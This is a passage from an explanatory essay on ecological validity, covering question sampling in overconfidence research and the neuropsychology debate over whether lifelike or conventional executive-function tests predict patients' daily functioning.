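Overconfidence disappeared when experimenters sampled the questions, but the question sets they compared also differed in topic and difficulty. Difficulty matters because the confidence scale starts at 50%. People who get 53% of the answers right have almost no room to be underconfident, so errors in their ratings tend to make them look overconfident. The sample was also narrow, since all 300 pairs came from 25 cities and used one question, about population.

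In 1994 Peter Juslin avoided the difference in topic by asking only about the countries of the world and varying how the questions were chosen. People asked to come up with good test questions picked some, and others were drawn at random. Participants were clearly overconfident on the picked questions, but their confidence was roughly accurate on the random ones. The people picking questions presumably found surprising facts more interesting, and they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

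Random sampling didn't always get rid of overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random and asked students which had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. On population, students got 68% right and were 75% confident. On graduation rates, they did no better than chance but were still about 66% confident. They probably had some impression of which states were well educated, but it didn't help them answer correctly. Gigerenzer's explanation depends on people knowing how good their cues are, which these students didn't.

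In 2000 Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson collected 130 data sets from studies that used two-choice questions. People were on average about 9 percentage points too confident in the 95 sets where experimenters had selected the questions, and about 1 point too confident in the 35 sets where the questions were sampled. The three researchers argued that difficulty alone couldn't explain the gap. The studies weren't randomly assigned to a method, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Together with Juslin's direct comparison, though, it is good evidence that much of the overconfidence seen in earlier studies came from the choice of questions.

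Overconfidence did survive random sampling of questions when people were asked for a range, such as two numbers between which they were 90% sure a country's population lay. Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues (1999) drew questions at random and found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions but a great deal with ranges, which were far too narrow. Some topics and some people were also more prone to overconfidence than others. Random sampling therefore showed that "people are overconfident" was too broad a claim, and that overconfidence depended on the choice of questions in the two-choice format but not with ranges.

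### How often judgment researchers sampled

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage found in a 2004 review that even Brunswik's own followers often fell short of representative design. The review covered judgment analysis, in which researchers show someone a series of cases, such as patients or job applicants, and work out from the responses how the person weighs each cue. Many researchers made up hypothetical cases by combining values of the cues, without preserving how the cues go together outside the study.

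Few studies had compared the two methods directly, so Dhami and colleagues had limited evidence on whether the choice between them changed the results. The overconfidence research was the clearest case in which it did. An older experiment shows that the two designs can give different answers without either being wrong. In 1978 Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau asked seven expert livestock judges to rate young female pigs. When the judges rated verbal descriptions that combined 11 characteristics factorially, they used between nine and 11 of the characteristics. When the same judges rated photographs of real pigs, fewer than three seemed to matter.

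In real pigs the characteristics are correlated, so a few of them account statistically for most of what a judge sees, and the analysis can't show whether she is using the rest. The factorial study showed how much information an expert can use. The photographs were closer to the job but less informative about how she did it. Nastase and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of representative sampling, because the variables stay correlated, as in observational research, and are harder to tell apart.

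### When one stimulus is enough

Wells and Windschitl don't think every study needs a large sample of stimuli. One is enough if instances of a category hardly differ in ways that affect the outcome. Researchers can also match stimuli on the features most likely to confound the comparison, as one researcher did with violent and nonviolent film scenes. The population of stimuli is often hard or impossible to define, and no rule sets how many are enough, so a critic could reject nearly any experiment for inadequate sampling.

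As Brunswik had pointed out, the demand for representative sampling is much harder to avoid when the conclusion is about how common something is. The same is true of a claim that one category of people or things differs from another.

Repeating an experiment with the same materials doesn't show whether the result holds for other materials. Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* discusses a finding that people who describe a robber's face in words are worse at recognizing it later. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants, but every participant watched the same video of one robber. Yarkoni argues that if the effect varies from video to video by a plausible amount, the true margin of error is far wider than the published one. He recommends that researchers assume a result holds only in situations very like the one they studied until they have evidence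 from other situations.

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with most of this in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, but thought that even Yarkoni's cautious rule could be too permissive. In his view, many published relationships don't hold even in the situations where researchers observed them, because a pattern in a small, noisy sample may be absent from the population. Varying the videos would not correct such a result.

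## Neuropsychology divides the term in two (1985 to 2024)

A neuropsychologist assesses people whose thinking or behavior may have changed because of brain injury, stroke or disease. She has to generalize from a few hours of testing to a patient's everyday life, and if she gets it wrong, the patient may go home unable to manage.

In the middle of the 20th century, neuropsychologists mostly used tests of thinking, movement and the senses to help locate brain damage, according to Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues (2022) in *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning*. Scans now locate it much better, so doctors increasingly refer patients to find out whether they can hold a job, handle money, drive or live alone. Lawyers want similar answers when compensation depends on how well a client functions. Some diagnoses also depend on everyday functioning, since a patient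 has major neurocognitive disorder (a category that includes dementia) only if cognitive problems interfere with independence.

But clinicians kept many of the old tests and borrowed others from experimental psychology. One of these is the Stroop test, in which people see the names of colors printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in green, and have to name the ink color without reading the word. Marcotte and colleagues explain how someone might connect this with driving. If the light turns red when a car is halfway across an intersection, the driver has to resist the reflex to brake. The connection is plausible, but testing it requires comparing Stroop scores with people's driving.

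Such comparisons were rare. *Ecological validity in neurocognitive assessment* (Pinto, Dores and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only about 1% of the studies in the main neuropsychology journals over 35 years dealt with how cognition relates to activities of daily living. By the late 1980s some neuropsychologists were questioning their own methods, and they began using "ecological validity" to name what was missing. *Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research on executive function* (Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues, 2024) found that use of the term in articles on neuropsychological assessment had grown more than twentyfold in 25 years. It is now more common in those articles than "criterion validity" or "predictive validity".

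### Card sorting and errands

Clinicians long regarded the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test as a key measure of frontal lobe damage. The patient matches each card in a deck to one of four cards on the table, and the examiner says only whether the match is right. The patient has to work out from this feedback whether to match by color, shape or number. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. People with frontal damage often keep using the old rule, but some do well on the test, and people with damage elsewhere can do badly.

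In Part A of the Trail Making Test, the patient draws a line through 25 numbered circles in order. In Part B, half the circles contain letters, and the patient alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on). The score is the time taken. In *Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology*, Diaz-Orueta, Blanco-Campal and colleagues (2020) note that some researchers think Part B measures cognitive flexibility and others think it measures visual processing speed, so it is hard to tell which daily skill a clinician should worry about when a patient is slow. They also point out that examiners work in quiet rooms and see only a small sample of a patient's behavior.

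Designers of lifelike tests tried to fix these problems by basing them on everyday tasks. In 1985 Barbara Wilson, Janet Cockburn and Alan Baddeley published the Rivermead Behavioural Memory Test. The patient learns the name of a person in a photograph, where a conventional memory test might use a list of words. The examiner also hides one of the patient's belongings, and the patient has to ask for it at the end of the session and remember where it is. When an alarm goes off partway through, the patient has to remember to ask a particular question.

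Wilson, Paul Burgess and others did the same for executive functions in the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome (BADS, 1996). In one part, a blank square stands for a field where the patient has lost keys, and he draws the path he would walk to find them. In another, he plans a route around a zoo while obeying rules about which paths he may use. The BADS also includes the Modified Six Elements Test, which has six small jobs.

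The most lifelike of these tests is the Multiple Errands Test, because patients do it in a real shopping street. Strokengine's *Multiple Errands Test (MET)* reports that Shallice and Burgess gave their patients a card with eight written tasks and the rules for doing them. Six tasks were simple, one depended on the time, and one had four parts. Shallice and Burgess devised the test as an experiment rather than a clinical test, but other researchers later adapted it for hospitals and a shopping mall, as Hansen, De Amicas and colleagues (2018) note.

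Parsons (2016) calls tests like card sorting construct-driven, because they start from an abstract mental ability, and contrasts them with the function-led tests that Burgess and colleagues called for.

### The patients who failed at errands

The three patients whom Shallice and Burgess described in 1991 also failed the original Six Elements Test. Like the errands, it consisted of several fairly simple tasks that the patients had to organize themselves, but it involved no shopping. An examiner could therefore test a demand of daily life, returning to unfinished jobs without a reminder, at a desk instead of on a street.

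Shallice and Burgess report in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* that only two of their three patients did well on other tests of frontal function. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), retelling the case in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, describe all three as otherwise unimpaired on tests of executive function. The difference matters because the case is the best-known reason for distrusting conventional tests, yet those tests did detect a problem in one of the three patients.

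### Verisimilitude and veridicality

A 1996 book on the ecological validity of neuropsychological testing, edited by Robert Sbordone and Charles Long, contained two definitions of the term. Sbordone defined it as the "functional and predictive relationship" between how patients perform on tests and how they behave in a variety of real-world settings. By this definition, the Trail Making Test would have ecological validity if patients' times predicted which of them could live alone, no matter what the test looked like.

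In another chapter, Franzen and Wilhelm divided the term into two parts:

- **Verisimilitude** is how similar the test is to the tasks and skills that people need in the "free and open environment", meaning life outside the clinic.
- **Veridicality** is how well the test results reflect or predict what happens there.

Veridicality is closer to Brunswik's idea than most later uses of his term, because it treats a test score as a cue to daily functioning. The main difference is that its cases are patients, whereas Brunswik's were usually situations or objects. The similarity seems accidental, because neuropsychologists tend to credit Brunswik with the loose meaning. Marcotte and colleagues, for instance, write that he coined the term to describe whether findings from a controlled setting generalize to the real world.

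Franzen later described verisimilitude as "topographical similarity", which suggests that the test should look like the daily task. Others, including Pinto and colleagues, take it to mean that the test makes the same mental demands. A test can meet one definition and not the other. If an examiner walked down the street with a patient and read out the errands one at a time, the test would look just like shopping, but the London patients might have managed it because the examiner would be doing the organizing. The Six Elements Test looks nothing like shopping, but it requires the kind of organizing that the patients had failed at.

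The word "veridical" has a second use in the field. Parsons reports the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg's argument that clinical tests measure only veridical decisions, which have a correct answer, whereas most decisions in life depend on what the person wants. A patient might sort every card correctly and still be unable to decide which apartment to rent. Clinicians therefore have to be careful about calling a test "veridical", because in Goldberg's sense the word is a criticism.

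### What evidence each one needs

To show verisimilitude, a test's designer has to describe what the daily task demands and show which of those demands the test includes. An afternoon of errands, for example, requires a person to choose an order, keep the rules in mind, watch the time, and remember a later errand while doing an earlier one. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of research on schizophrenia, describes verisimilitude as a matter of judgment without any empirical indicator. Some researchers ask participants how lifelike a test felt, but this measures only their impressions.

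To show veridicality, a researcher must correlate a group of patients' scores with an outcome measure for the same patients. Nobody has a perfect record of how a person functions, so Marcotte and colleagues review the options for measuring it.

| Outcome measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The patient's own report | Some patients are unaware of their problems, and depressed patients may underrate themselves |
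| A relative's report | The strain of caring can bias it, and the relative may see the patient only in some situations |
| A clinician's rating | The clinician sees the patient briefly, in the clinic |
| Practical tasks, such as writing a check | The patient may pay bills online at home, and has none of his usual reminders |
| Records of work or driving | Losing a job can have other causes, and crashes are rare |

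These measures don't always agree closely. Pinto and colleagues found that researchers relied mostly on questionnaires completed by patients or people who knew them, particularly versions of the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, which is part of the BADS.

A weak correlation may therefore result from a problem with the outcome measure rather than the test. Marcotte and colleagues add that researchers use the same kind of practical task sometimes as a predictor and sometimes as the outcome. One researcher could show that card sorting predicts performance on a practical task in the clinic and call this prediction of daily life, while another is still testing whether the practical task predicts anything at home. So a claim of veridicality is complete only if it includes the outcome, for example "predicts how well caregivers say the patient handles money".

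### How 90 articles used the term

Suchy and colleagues wanted to know which meaning neuropsychologists had in mind. In February 2023, they searched two databases for studies of executive-function tests modeled on daily life whose authors called the tests ecologically valid or used similar words. They included 90 articles from 1998 to 2022, each read by at least two members of the team.

Only 28 articles defined the term. Fourteen required both resemblance and prediction, 10 required prediction alone and four required resemblance alone. Six others mostly avoided the word "validity" and used phrases such as "ecologically relevant", so Suchy and colleagues set them aside. Suchy and colleagues had to infer the meaning in the remaining 56. In 30 of these, the authors drew a conclusion about ecological validity from their results, which showed what they counted as evidence. In the other 26, the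 authors simply called the test ecologically valid.

| Articles | Prediction alone | Both | Resemblance alone | Something else, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with a definition | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 with a conclusion drawn from results | 18 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 26 that only used the label | 1 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Authors who defined the term nearly always included prediction, but most who used it only as a label meant resemblance or didn't make their meaning clear. In the articles that drew a conclusion from results, the "something else" was usually a correlation with other tests, or the test's ability to tell patients from healthy people. Neither shows how anyone manages at home. Two tests can agree and both be poor guides to daily life. Alderman and colleagues found that their simplified errands test separated neurological patients from healthy people even after allowing for IQ. This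 shows that the test is sensitive to brain disorders, but a clinician also needs to know whether a patient who scores badly is likely to have trouble with real errands.

Some authors contradicted their own definitions. In 2009 Chevignard and colleagues defined ecological validity partly as prediction, then found no association between their cooking test for children and two measures of daily functioning, and still called the test ecologically valid. They tested only ten children with brain injuries and 18 without, so they could easily have missed a real association, but their study provided no evidence of one. Other researchers found that their lifelike test was related to daily functioning and called this concurrent or convergent validity, without mentioning ecological validity.

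In the first five years, every article treated prediction as at least part of ecological validity. Later, some authors relied on appearance alone, although the two-part definition has become somewhat more common again in the past decade. Studies of specific patient groups were the most likely to rely on appearance. Suchy and colleagues suggest that researchers in these studies use the lifelike test as a stand-in for daily life, so they see nothing for it to predict.

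These counts depend on judgment. The readers initially disagreed about whether 13 of the 90 articles contained a definition, and settled all their disagreements by discussion. The review also left out studies of conventional tests. Card sorting does not resemble daily life, so researchers who call it ecologically valid nearly always mean that it predicts something. Suchy and colleagues acknowledge that including those studies would probably have raised the share of articles that used the term to mean prediction.

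### From "looks unlike life" to "can't predict life"

Suchy and colleagues think the mixture of meanings has led the field into a fallacy:

1. Conventional tests don't resemble daily life, so they lack ecological validity.
2. Ecological validity is the ability to predict daily functioning.
3. Therefore, conventional tests can't predict daily functioning.

The term means resemblance in the first statement and prediction in the second. If it means resemblance in both, the second statement is false. If it means prediction in both, the first doesn't follow, because a test's appearance doesn't determine what it predicts.

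Researchers have made opposite claims about whether conventional tests are ecologically valid. Suchy and colleagues list 13 studies in which researchers found a relation between conventional tests and daily functioning and concluded that the tests were ecologically valid. They also list a dozen articles about lifelike tests in which researchers state as fact that conventional tests lack ecological validity. Some of these researchers may have meant only that conventional tests look artificial, or that they miss some abilities people need every day. But a clinician who takes ecological validity to mean that a test predicts daily functioning could conclude that conventional tests are useless for deciding whether someone can live alone.

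The same mistake also favors lifelike tests. In 1998 Burgess and colleagues wrote that a test which is a "formalized version of real-world activity" is "inherently ecologically valid", and Alderman and colleagues repeated the idea in 2003. Others claimed that the usual doubts about whether a test predicts daily functioning did not apply to their lifelike test. Suchy and colleagues object that every other kind of validity requires evidence. Burgess and colleagues did compare their tests with patients' daily functioning, even though their claim implied that this was unnecessary.

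The idea of inherent validity has some merit, since watching a patient shop on a particular street is about as direct as evidence gets of whether he can shop there. But a clinician usually wants to know how he will manage next month, in other places and with nobody watching. Marcotte and colleagues describe many lifelike tests as measures of functional capacity, meaning what a person can do in the best circumstances, which may be more than he does at home. They also see a trade-off, because a test that closely copies one task in one place may be a poorer guide to other tasks elsewhere. A lifelike test can also be a poorer guide to the task it resembles than a less lifelike one. Ziemnik and Suchy (2019) found that a test of making sequences of movements predicted how accurately 50 older people took their medication better than a test in which they filled a pillbox.

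In a companion review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), Suchy and others found that researchers sometimes mistake a test's similarity to daily tasks for evidence that it predicts daily life, and so don't check whether it does. They want researchers to use several outcome measures, allow for other explanations, and report incremental validity, which is how much a new test adds to the prediction that existing tests already give. Incremental validity is a stricter standard than correlation, because a lifelike test may predict daily functioning well and still not be worth an hour of a patient's time if a quicker test predicts it equally well.

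Holleman and colleagues had asked journal editors to insist on definitions. Suchy and colleagues agree but think this isn't enough, since authors ignore even their own definitions. They propose that neuropsychologists give up the term and write "criterion validity" when they mean prediction. They also point out that researchers have developed more than 50 new tests for the sake of ecological validity, but only the BADS has reached regular clinical use. Clinicians may have avoided the others for reasons such as cost or habit, so their limited use doesn't show that the tests are bad.

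Criterion validity covers only half of what the old term meant. The errands were illuminating because Shallice and Burgess could explain which demand the patients failed to meet, and criterion validity doesn't cover that explanation. A clinician planning rehabilitation needs the explanation as well as a forecast, but she can give it without calling it validity, by describing what the test requires and where the same requirement comes up in the patient's day.

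### A checklist for test designers

Pinto and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make ecological validity possible to rate. They analyzed about 80 articles with the term in their titles and found it defined through representativeness, generalization, prediction and transfer. They reduced these to the first two. Their "representativeness" is roughly verisimilitude, not Brunswik's sampling, and their "generalization" is roughly veridicality.

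Their checklist has six parts:

- the development of the test
- its administration
- the evidence of ecological validity
- scoring and reporting
- extra criteria for computerized and virtual-reality tests
- additional information, such as its clinical usefulness

The user rates each item from −1 (inadequate) through 0 (adequate) to 2 (excellent), or −2 if there isn't enough information to judge. Many items are about resemblance. A test scores higher if it takes place in a natural or at least simulated setting, involves multitasking and distractions, and gives people about as much time as they would need in daily life.

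The most useful items concern the fit between the test and the person. A shopping task reveals little about someone who never did the shopping, because failure may not indicate any change. Estimating how long it takes to clean a house's windows is harder for someone who has never cleaned them. Pinto and colleagues therefore want examiners to record how familiar each task is, how often the patient does it at home, and whether anyone helps. They conclude that no test is ecologically valid for everybody, which resembles Brunswik's view that a cue has a separate validity in each environment.

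The checklist's weakness is that it mostly rewards resemblance. Only four of its nearly 60 items are about evidence, and one of those is about verisimilitude. The other three are about whether the researchers assessed veridicality, which statistical method they used, and whether they had more than one outcome measure. If someone simply added up the ratings, a test with −2 on these three items and the top rating on all the others would still get about 90% of the maximum. Pinto and colleagues also recommend that a test's name mention its ecological validity, so a test could make the claim in its name even if no one had shown that it predicts daily life.

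They also assume that generalization depends on representativeness, so a less lifelike test should predict less well. The studies of conventional tests that Suchy and colleagues cite count against a strong version of this assumption. Pinto and colleagues treat the question as partly open, since they call for longitudinal studies comparing how well tests with high and low checklist scores predict patients' outcomes.

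## Which tests predict daily functioning (1998 to 2020s)

Conventional tests predict daily functioning moderately well. In direct comparisons, scores on lifelike tests have rarely correlated more strongly with outcome measures, though many designers of lifelike tests assume they predict daily life better. But researchers made several of those comparisons with healthy people, who have few of the impairments that tests for brain-injured patients are designed to detect.

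### How much conventional tests predict

Naomi Chaytor and Maureen Schmitter-Edgecombe reviewed the early research in *The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests* (2003). They concluded that many tests predict everyday cognitive skills moderately well, and do so best when the outcome measure covers the same ability as the test. A memory test, for example, should be better at predicting how often someone forgets appointments than whether they can hold a job. Marcotte and colleagues describe a related pattern for broad outcomes such as employment. A combined score from many tests, which covers a similarly broad range of abilities, often predicts these outcomes best.

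Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe were less sure what else affects how well tests predict daily functioning. They said more research was needed on the type of patient, the severity of the illness, the time since the injury, whether the test was lifelike, and whether a relative or a clinician had judged the outcome. They also wanted a standard outcome measure for each ability, because studies that measure different outcomes are hard to compare.

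Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since quantified this "moderate" relationship. According to Marcotte and colleagues, cognition accounts on average for 21 to 27% of the variance in everyday functioning (correlations of about .46 to .52), though individual studies range from 0 to 80%. In several of the meta-analyses, tests of executive functions were the strongest and most consistent predictors. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that often precedes dementia, the best single predictor was Part B of the Trail Making Test, even though it does not resemble tasks people do at home.

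Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, found that four conventional tests together explained a similar share of the variance in everyday executive functioning, 18 to 20%. The tests were Trail Making, card sorting, the Stroop test, and a test of producing words under a rule.

Other researchers draw more negative conclusions from the evidence. *Error monitoring and daily life executive functioning* describes the relation between laboratory measures and daily life as weak or absent, and *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children* describes executive tests as having "very low or no ecological validity". Some of this disagreement is only about wording, because one person may call a correlation of .45 moderate and another weak. But the outcome measures also differ. The more negative conclusions rest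 largely on rating scales, while the meta-analyses that Marcotte and colleagues cite also include practical tasks.

*The ecological validity of tests of executive function* (Burgess, Alderman and colleagues, 1998) was an influential early study of how well lifelike tests predict daily functioning. In it, 92 patients with various neurological conditions and 216 control participants took six tests, some conventional and some lifelike, which produced ten measures. Relatives or carers filled in a questionnaire about each patient's everyday problems. Every test, including the conventional ones, predicted at least some of those problems.

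With 92 patients, a correlation of about .2 is enough for statistical significance but explains only 4% of the variance. So the result shows that each test had some predictive value, but not that any predicted well. Burgess and colleagues also found that the tests and symptoms fell into three groups, involving holding back responses, carrying out intentions, and a kind of memory. Different tests were associated with different groups, so a clinician shouldn't expect one test to predict every kind of problem.

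### Why the correlations stay well below 1

Random error limits how strongly a test can correlate with an outcome measure. One can think of each score as a stable part plus an error that differs each time, and reliability is the share of the variance that belongs to the stable part. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, only the stable parts can correlate, but the calculation still divides by the full spread of the scores. The highest correlation one can expect to observe is therefore

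√(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

If a test and a measure of daily functioning have reliabilities of .8 and .7, the limit on their correlation is √.56, or about .75. An observed correlation of .5 therefore implies a correlation of about .67 between the stable parts of the two scores. The observed correlation explains 25% of the variance in the scores, while the implied one explains about 45% of the variance in their stable parts.

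A researcher who wants to know how closely two abilities are related can use the higher figure, but a clinician can't, because she has only the patient's actual score, which includes the error.

The limit on observed correlations is much lower for some lifelike tests. In the comparison of the lifelike Modified Six Elements Test with the D-KEFS battery, 93 healthy older people took both, and one outcome measure was a set of practical laboratory tasks with a reliability of .85. The D-KEFS battery had a reliability of .90, so its correlation with that outcome could reach about .87. The Modified Six Elements Test had a reliability of about .45, so its limit was .62. If both tests measured abilities with a true correlation of .5 with the outcome, the observed correlations would be about .44 and .31, and the lifelike test would look worse even if its content were just as relevant.

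This instability may be hard to fix because the Six Elements Test partly measures how people handle an unfamiliar problem, and the problem is no longer unfamiliar the second time they take it.

The limit holds only if the errors are unrelated, and sometimes they aren't. When someone takes the test and does the practical tasks on the same day, a bad night's sleep lowers both scores, which makes the correlation too high. Most studies measure both at about the same time. The 93 volunteers did three weeks of chores at home after the testing session, so one bad day could not have produced the correlation between their scores and the chores.

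### Lifelike and conventional tests side by side

Studies comparing the Modified Six Elements Test with daily functioning have had mixed results. At least a dozen found a relation with practical tasks or rating scales, and at least seven found none. They had between 24 and 120 participants, and about half had fewer than 50. If the true correlation were .3, a study of 48 people would find a statistically significant result slightly more than half the time. The mixed results are therefore about what one would expect from a modest relation and small samples.

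The four D-KEFS subtests cover more abilities than a single test, which could alone explain why the D-KEFS predicted daily functioning better than the lifelike Six Elements Test among the 93 volunteers. The researchers therefore compared each subtest with the Six Elements Test separately. In nine of the 12 comparisons (four subtests and three outcomes), the conventional subtest still correlated with the outcome after they controlled for the lifelike test. The full battery also remained a predictor after they controlled for age, education, depression, general cognitive status and speed.

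The finding against the lifelike test is less decisive. Without the two mildly impaired participants, the test's correlation with the home chores was still about .20. The p-value of .055 was too close to the usual .05 significance threshold to suggest that the relation had disappeared.

Suchy's earlier comparison of the lifelike Pillbox Test with an abstract hand-movement task used a better outcome measure than most studies. In *Ecological validity of performance-based measures of executive functions*, Ziemnik and Suchy (2019) counted participants' pills every week for eight weeks. The abstract task explained more of the variance in how accurately people took their medication, and it better distinguished those who managed it well from those who didn't.

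The Pillbox Test may resemble the wrong part of taking medication. Filling a pillbox once, with an examiner watching, is different from remembering to take the pills every day for two months. But a sample of 50 can't establish how much better one test is than another, and a pill count shows only how many pills have left the container, not whether the person took them.

Suchy and others also reported in 2022 that realistic features don't necessarily improve prediction. The studies aren't entirely independent evidence, though, because they came from one research group and about 50 of the later study's 93 volunteers had taken part in earlier studies, including the 2022 one.

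*Capturing daily-life executive impairments in adults* compared how well two test batteries predicted adults' questionnaire ratings of their own everyday problems, and found little difference. The conventional battery consisted of card sorting, Trail Making, color naming and word production, and the other consisted of tasks the researchers called ecological. Neither battery was strongly related to the ratings, and the ecological tasks predicted only one kind of problem, difficulty controlling emotions. The two tasks behind that prediction were a card game about risky gains and losses and a measurement of how much a brow muscle contracts when a noise startles someone, neither of which looks much like daily life. The sample was small and high-functioning, so the study can't rule out a difference among patients.

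*Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* examined 32 articles whose authors concluded from their results that a new lifelike test was ecologically valid. Only 19 based this conclusion on the test's relation to daily functioning. The others relied on evidence such as correlations with other measures, differences between groups, or feedback from participants.

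Most of the 19 studies had serious flaws. They used rating scales as the outcome, had few participants for the number of variables, and didn't account for other explanations or for the number of comparisons they made. The problems were worst in studies of "naturalistic" tests.

These flaws can easily make useless tests appear to predict functioning. If a researcher uses eight useless scores to predict the functioning of 40 patients, the scores will still explain about 20% of the variance in that sample on average (8 divided by 39), because the analysis fits them to chance patterns. That is as much as the four conventional tests explained in 2006. And if she correlates ten test scores with 20 questionnaire items, she should expect about ten of the 200 correlations to be significant by chance.

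Chevignard's group found no relation between its cooking test for children and daily functioning, but still called the test ecologically valid. Clark and colleagues in 2017 and Gilboa and colleagues in 2019 each did the same with a lifelike test.

### What a second test adds

A clinician who already gives conventional tests needs to know whether a lifelike test would improve her forecast. To measure this incremental validity, researchers predict the outcome from the conventional test alone, add the lifelike test, and see how much more variance the two explain together:

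R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

R² is the share of variance in the outcome that the two tests explain together, r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the conventional test correlates at .5 with daily functioning and the lifelike test at .4.

| Correlation between the two tests | Variance explained by both | Added by the lifelike test |
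|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 16 points |
| .2 | 34% | 9 points |
| .6 | 27% | 2 points |
| .8 | 25% | 0 points |

In every row, the lifelike test explains 16% of the variance in daily functioning when used alone. But if it correlates at .8 with the conventional test, it adds nothing to what the conventional score already predicts. A lifelike test therefore helps most when it measures something the other tests leave out.

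The usual batteries do seem to miss some abilities. Marcotte and colleagues mention remembering to do things later, remembering the order of events, and noticing one's own mistakes. Researchers have found that adding measures of these abilities to traditional tests helps predict everyday functioning. The improvement comes from the ability being tested, and an abstract task might measure it just as well as a lifelike one.

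When two tests measure the same ability, an analysis that includes both attributes most of the prediction to the more reliable one. This may be why the Modified Six Elements Test added nothing to the D-KEFS among the 93 volunteers, even though its content was relevant. The test is also only one of the BADS's six parts, and the researchers acknowledged that the whole battery might have done better.

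### Outcome measures that disagree

The three measures of the 93 volunteers' daily functioning did not all agree. Scores on the practical laboratory tasks correlated with the questionnaire about independence, but performance on the home chores was not significantly related to either, although over 90% of the participants who were asked said that the chores resembled things they normally do. A test could therefore predict "daily functioning" in one study and not in another only because the researchers chose different outcome measures.

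The three measures may capture different things. The chores had little structure and required people to remember them at the right time, whereas the laboratory tasks came with an examiner and instructions. Some questionnaire items also could not correlate with any test, because the volunteers were so independent that they all gave the same answer.

Marcotte and colleagues report that trouble finding words may influence relatives' judgments of someone's memory more than forgetting does. Patients sometimes blame physical problems for cognitive difficulties. Healthy people, though, may be better judges of themselves than their relatives are, because they know about the mistakes they corrected and the things they had to check twice.

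*Measuring executive dysfunction in an acute rehabilitation setting* (2005) compared the BADS results of 64 people with traumatic brain injuries with ratings on the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, a 20-item scale, to find out whose ratings to trust. Ratings by the patient's occupational therapist or neuropsychologist were sensitive to the problems that the BADS detected. Ratings by patients and family members were less accurate, and the researchers recommended that trained professionals complete the questionnaire.

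But "accurate" here means "in agreement with the BADS". Researchers who study lifelike tests usually do the reverse and check the tests against questionnaires. If a relative reports problems that the BADS doesn't detect, the relative may be wrong, or the test may have missed something that happens only at home, and comparing the two can't show which. Marcotte and colleagues note that clinicians' judgments may match test scores more closely than caregivers' reports do because clinicians and tests both observe the patient in the same structured setting. Agreement between a clinician and a test therefore may not reflect how the patient functions in daily life.

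Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring behavior directly. Ziemnik and Suchy's pill counts didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Marcotte and colleagues describe sensors in homes, cars and phones that record driving, sleep or time spent outside. Researchers still have to show that these measures are reliable, and they have to deal with the costs and loss of privacy. Combining several outcome measures can make a study more sensitive, but it creates more opportunities for false positives.

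### What test scores leave out

Even a perfect test of ability would not perfectly predict behavior, because what people can do differs from what they do. Marcotte and colleagues describe this distinction in the neuropsychologist Gerald Goldstein's terms, where "ability" is a skill a person has and "function" is the use of that skill in particular surroundings.

In 1998 Evans and colleagues described R.P., a woman with damage to both frontal lobes who had difficulty acting on her intentions. They gave her a pager to remind her of regular activities and a checklist to help her out of a repetitive routine, and both worked. Ten years later she had stopped using them and had considerable problems in everyday life, but her neuropsychological functioning had not changed, so her test scores would not have predicted the difference in her daily life.

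One case can't show how much such aids matter for patients in general. But a 2019 study cited by Marcotte and colleagues found that people's use of strategies such as reminders helped predict whether they completed an everyday memory task, even after the researchers accounted for general cognition, questionnaires and practical tests. People also sometimes try harder in the clinic than in daily life. Someone may group the words on a memory test by meaning to help recall them, but never do this with a shopping list.

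Surroundings also matter. A mild decline may be obvious in a demanding job but go unnoticed in a routine one, so two people with identical scores can have very different outcomes. Chaytor and colleagues therefore wanted clinicians to formally assess the strategies patients use and the cognitive demands of their surroundings, alongside the usual tests. Marcotte and colleagues write that few studies assess people's surroundings in a standardized way.

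Emotional state can also make people perform differently in the clinic than at home. *Neuropsychological Research in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that tests predict everyday functioning less well in psychiatric patients. A patient may do well in a quiet room but struggle elsewhere because symptoms interfere. Some people instead become anxious during testing and do worse than they would at home.

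These gaps are a particular problem when a clinician has to make a yes-or-no decision. According to Marcotte and colleagues, several studies have found tests that predict driving ability modestly well, but most of these studies don't provide a cutoff score for deciding whether a patient is fit to drive. Motivation, experience, medication and road conditions also affect how someone drives.

### The case for lifelike tests

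The strongest argument for lifelike tests comes from patients whose everyday problems conventional tests miss. The best-known are the three patients on the London street and the accountant EVR, but other researchers have described similar cases. Such cases can occur even when conventional tests correlate respectably with daily functioning on average, and a calculation shows how many to expect.

If scores and daily functioning are both normally distributed and correlate at .5, a clinician who flags the lowest-scoring tenth of people will identify only about a third of the tenth with the worst daily functioning. About two thirds of the people she flags will not be in that worst-functioning tenth. We should therefore expect some patients to test well and function badly, even at conventional tests' current level of success. A lifelike test with the same correlation would miss just as many people,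 but they might be different people, which would be a good reason to use both.

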